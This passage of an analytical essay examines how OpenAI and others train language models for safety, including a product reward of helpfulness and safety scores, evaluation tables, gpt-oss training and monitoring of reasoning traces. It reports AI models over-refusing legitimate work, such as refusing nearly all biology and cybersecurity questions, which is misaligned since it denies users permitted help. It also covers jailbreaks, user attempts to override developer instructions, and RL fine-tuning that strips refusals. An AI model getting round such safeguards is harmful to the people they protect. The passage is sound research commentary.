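In the RL stage, one reward model gives each response a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that fully complies with the policy has $s=1$, a severe or definite violation has $s=0$, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or serving the user's interests in another way, such as by offering a clear explanation and a safer alternative. Both of GPT-5's reward models see only the prompt and the final answer, a point that OpenAI's article on o1 had left open.

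The table uses invented scores to show how the reward might work on the pyrogen question. The last column shows a simple refusal reward for a prompt that the model should refuse under the policy.

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ | Refusal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circuit specification | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| General advice with one usable figure | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0 |
| General advice and references to standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
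| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |

The one-sentence refusal is the best possible response under the refusal reward, but under the product it earns only slightly more than the full specification. Yuan and colleagues do not name their RL algorithm, but if GRPO compared these four responses, their advantages would be about −1.17, 1.04, 0.94 and −0.82. Training would therefore discourage the bare refusal almost as strongly as the dangerous answer. The model could no longer earn a high reward just by refusing, which is what led to over-refusal in the experiments with only harmful prompts.

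Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a lower safety score reduces the reward for extra helpfulness, and a severe violation reduces it to zero. If the scores were added, a dangerous answer would get a higher reward as it became more useful.

The invented scores also show a weakness, because the answer with one usable figure earns slightly more than the fully safe one. Its extra helpfulness outweighs a small safety penalty. A developer can prevent this only by scoring minor violations harshly enough, and the paper does not give the scale OpenAI used.

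### Results against refusal training

OpenAI compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment, using a setup like o4-mini's to train two models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

An automated grader scored four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

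In the controlled comparison, the model trained with safe completions was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model in one area, malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. A reward that tolerates small violations in exchange for helpfulness would produce this result, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

Human reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated each response from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) and chose the more helpful one, with ties allowed.

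| Model | Rated safe (2 or 3) | Average safety rating | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 2.51 | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 2.57 | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 2.46 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 2.59 | 56% |

Helpfulness improves much more than safety. The human ratings avoid the possible bias of a grader that applies OpenAI's own policy.

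The automated helpfulness scores need more caution. On malicious prompts, safe completions raised the average by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so adding advice to every refusal would raise the score by a full point, and the reward had trained the model to add such advice. The grader also scored helpfulness only on safe responses, so the two models' averages do not cover exactly the same prompts.

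GPT-5 Thinking's failures tended to be less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including some harmless ones, 14.7% of its unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, and the one trained with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

The paper reports no mathematics or coding benchmarks, so it cannot show whether safe completions affect reasoning accuracy. It also cannot show whether SFT or RL produced the gains, because the controlled comparison changed both the SFT examples and the reward. A third model with the new SFT examples and the old refusal reward would have separated the effects of the two changes.

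### The open gpt-oss models

OpenAI also described how it trained the gpt-oss models, which have 117 and 21 billion parameters and run without its filters. It first removed some harmful material from their training text, especially dangerous knowledge about biology. It then used RL similar to o3's to teach them to reason, and deliberative alignment to teach them to refuse disallowed requests and resist jailbreaks.

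OpenAI chose not to put direct optimisation pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning traces, so that developers could monitor them for misbehaviour. OpenAI presumably means that it did not base any reward on the traces, because SFT on example traces also shapes what a model writes. It warns developers not to show users unfiltered traces, since they may contain text that breaks its safety policies. Kim and Kumar's sample included traces from the smaller gpt-oss model, and most traces in the sample contained little harmful content.

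The company tested the models on multi-turn conversations designed to resemble difficult real use. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not violate the company's policies, for five of the eleven categories and as an unweighted average over all eleven.

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illegal activity | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 57.3 |
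| Violent illegal activity | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 63.3 |
| Self-harm instructions | 91.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 73.5 |
| Threatening harassment | 83.2 | 81.9 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 88.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 81.2 |

GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, averages only 1.4 points below o4-mini, a reasoning model, and scores higher in six of the eleven categories. The reasoning models have their clearest lead on requests for instructions for doing something dangerous. For these requests, a policy has to distinguish information from practical help, so reasoning about the policy may matter most there. But the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

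On jailbreaks based on StrongREJECT, both gpt-oss models gave safe responses at least 96% of the time, about as often as o4-mini. They were worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions. In a test where the user tries to make the model grant access that the developer's instructions forbid, the larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini.

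The card has no section on over-refusal, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the models also refuse. The larger model solved 95.8% of AIME 2024 without tools, but OpenAI reports no score from before the safety training, so the effect of that training on reasoning is unknown.

Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also use RL to remove an open-weight model's refusals, whichever method put them there. To find out what an attacker could do, OpenAI trained the larger model further with RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, an approach it calls highly effective.

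### Longer reports, little more about training

In spring 2025, companies seemed to be disclosing less. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limitations and safety results. Google had promised to publish such information at a summit in Seoul the year before. Fortune later reported that experts criticized the card Google did publish as too thin. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

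At least some companies have since published more detailed reports on safety tests. Google DeepMind describes its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) as more informative than its earlier cards. Anthropic was already publishing long reports. Its card for the Claude 4 models had 122 pages, with 36 on dangerous capabilities and 29 on alignment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

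The added detail in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is mostly about monitoring. Going by its contents list, more than 25 pages cover how well monitors can detect misbehaviour, including from the model's reasoning. The section on data and training takes up about one page, and the one on training in alignment values less than a page.

OpenAI has also begun to describe its methods by referring to earlier documents. In the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* from December 2025, it says GPT-5.2's safety measures are largely the same as those in the two previous cards. In its October 2026 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, it still lists its tests of difficult requests under "Safe Completions". These documents suggest that the goal has stayed the same since 2025, but they don't establish whether the reward has changed.

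OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a part on safety training and evaluation among the safeguards. Mowshowitz had complained in *GPT-5.6*, a review of an earlier model, that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain.

Law and outside pressure have led companies to disclose some new information about their data. Under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI published a summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. It describes the sources in general terms and lists the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges on the form. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of a project that compares developers' openness, records that Amazon obtained data for Nova through licensing, web crawling, synthetic generation and human annotation. Outsiders can't learn from either disclosure how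 many examples taught a model to refuse, or what the traces in those examples contained.

Companies therefore disclose more about test results and monitoring than they used to, but there is much less sign that they disclose more about the safety recipe itself. OpenAI's most detailed explanations date from December 2024 and August 2025. Ergo, the newest open model of any size from an American company, came out on 1 December 2026, and Amazon (2026) introduced it mainly by describing its coding scores, speed and cost.

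### Why product scores cannot separate SFT from RL

With so few recipes public, it is tempting to compare the products instead and credit the safest one's training method. The most obvious obstacle is the filter around the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share $u$ of harmful requests, and a filter catches a share $c$ of those answers. The user then sees a harmful answer at the rate

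$$u_{\text{product}} = u\,(1-c)$$

If a model fails 10% of the time and a filter catches 90% of those failures, the product fails 1% of the time. A much safer model that fails 2% of the time but has no filter looks twice as dangerous. DeepSeek's filter, for example, made R1 look safer than o1 under jailbreak attacks without any change to R1's training.

Filters also distort measurements of over-refusal. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers often saw Fable 5 refuse in other areas. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the refusal rate was about 35%, and the service switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway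 through a task. A score that includes such answers reflects the combined behavior of two models and a set of classifiers.

For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. A developer can therefore reduce over-refusal in the product without retraining the model.

System prompts have a similar effect. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in its claude.ai app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the bare API. It largely dealt with Mythos 5's weaker responses about suicide and self-harm by rewriting that prompt. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when an account has been flagged as high-risk, so the same model can answer the same request differently for different users. xAI offers Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but its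 *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) measures safety mainly with the single agent.

Even without all these layers, the models themselves would still differ. The two gpt-oss models share a safety method, yet the larger one is 3.4 points safer on average and 10.1 points safer on sexual content involving minors. A difference in model size alone could therefore easily hide an advantage as small as the one Jia and colleagues found for RL over SFT, or be mistaken for one.

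In OpenAI's two comparisons, GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.13 points higher than o3 on the reviewers' safety scale, while the controlled change in safety training produced a gain of 0.06. So about half of the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking might come from other differences, such as their data and general ability. This split is rough, because a stronger model may also learn more from the same safety training.

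The best way to separate the effects of SFT and RL is to test the same model, without filters, after each stage. The study of Gemini's SFT stage came close to this test and found little difference between the models at that stage and the finished models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes one of the models in that study as the company's most advanced for complex tasks at the time, so the result is not limited to small models. The Beam report also compares the two stages, but its RL used so few harmless prompts that the rise in over-refusal may not be typical of RL.
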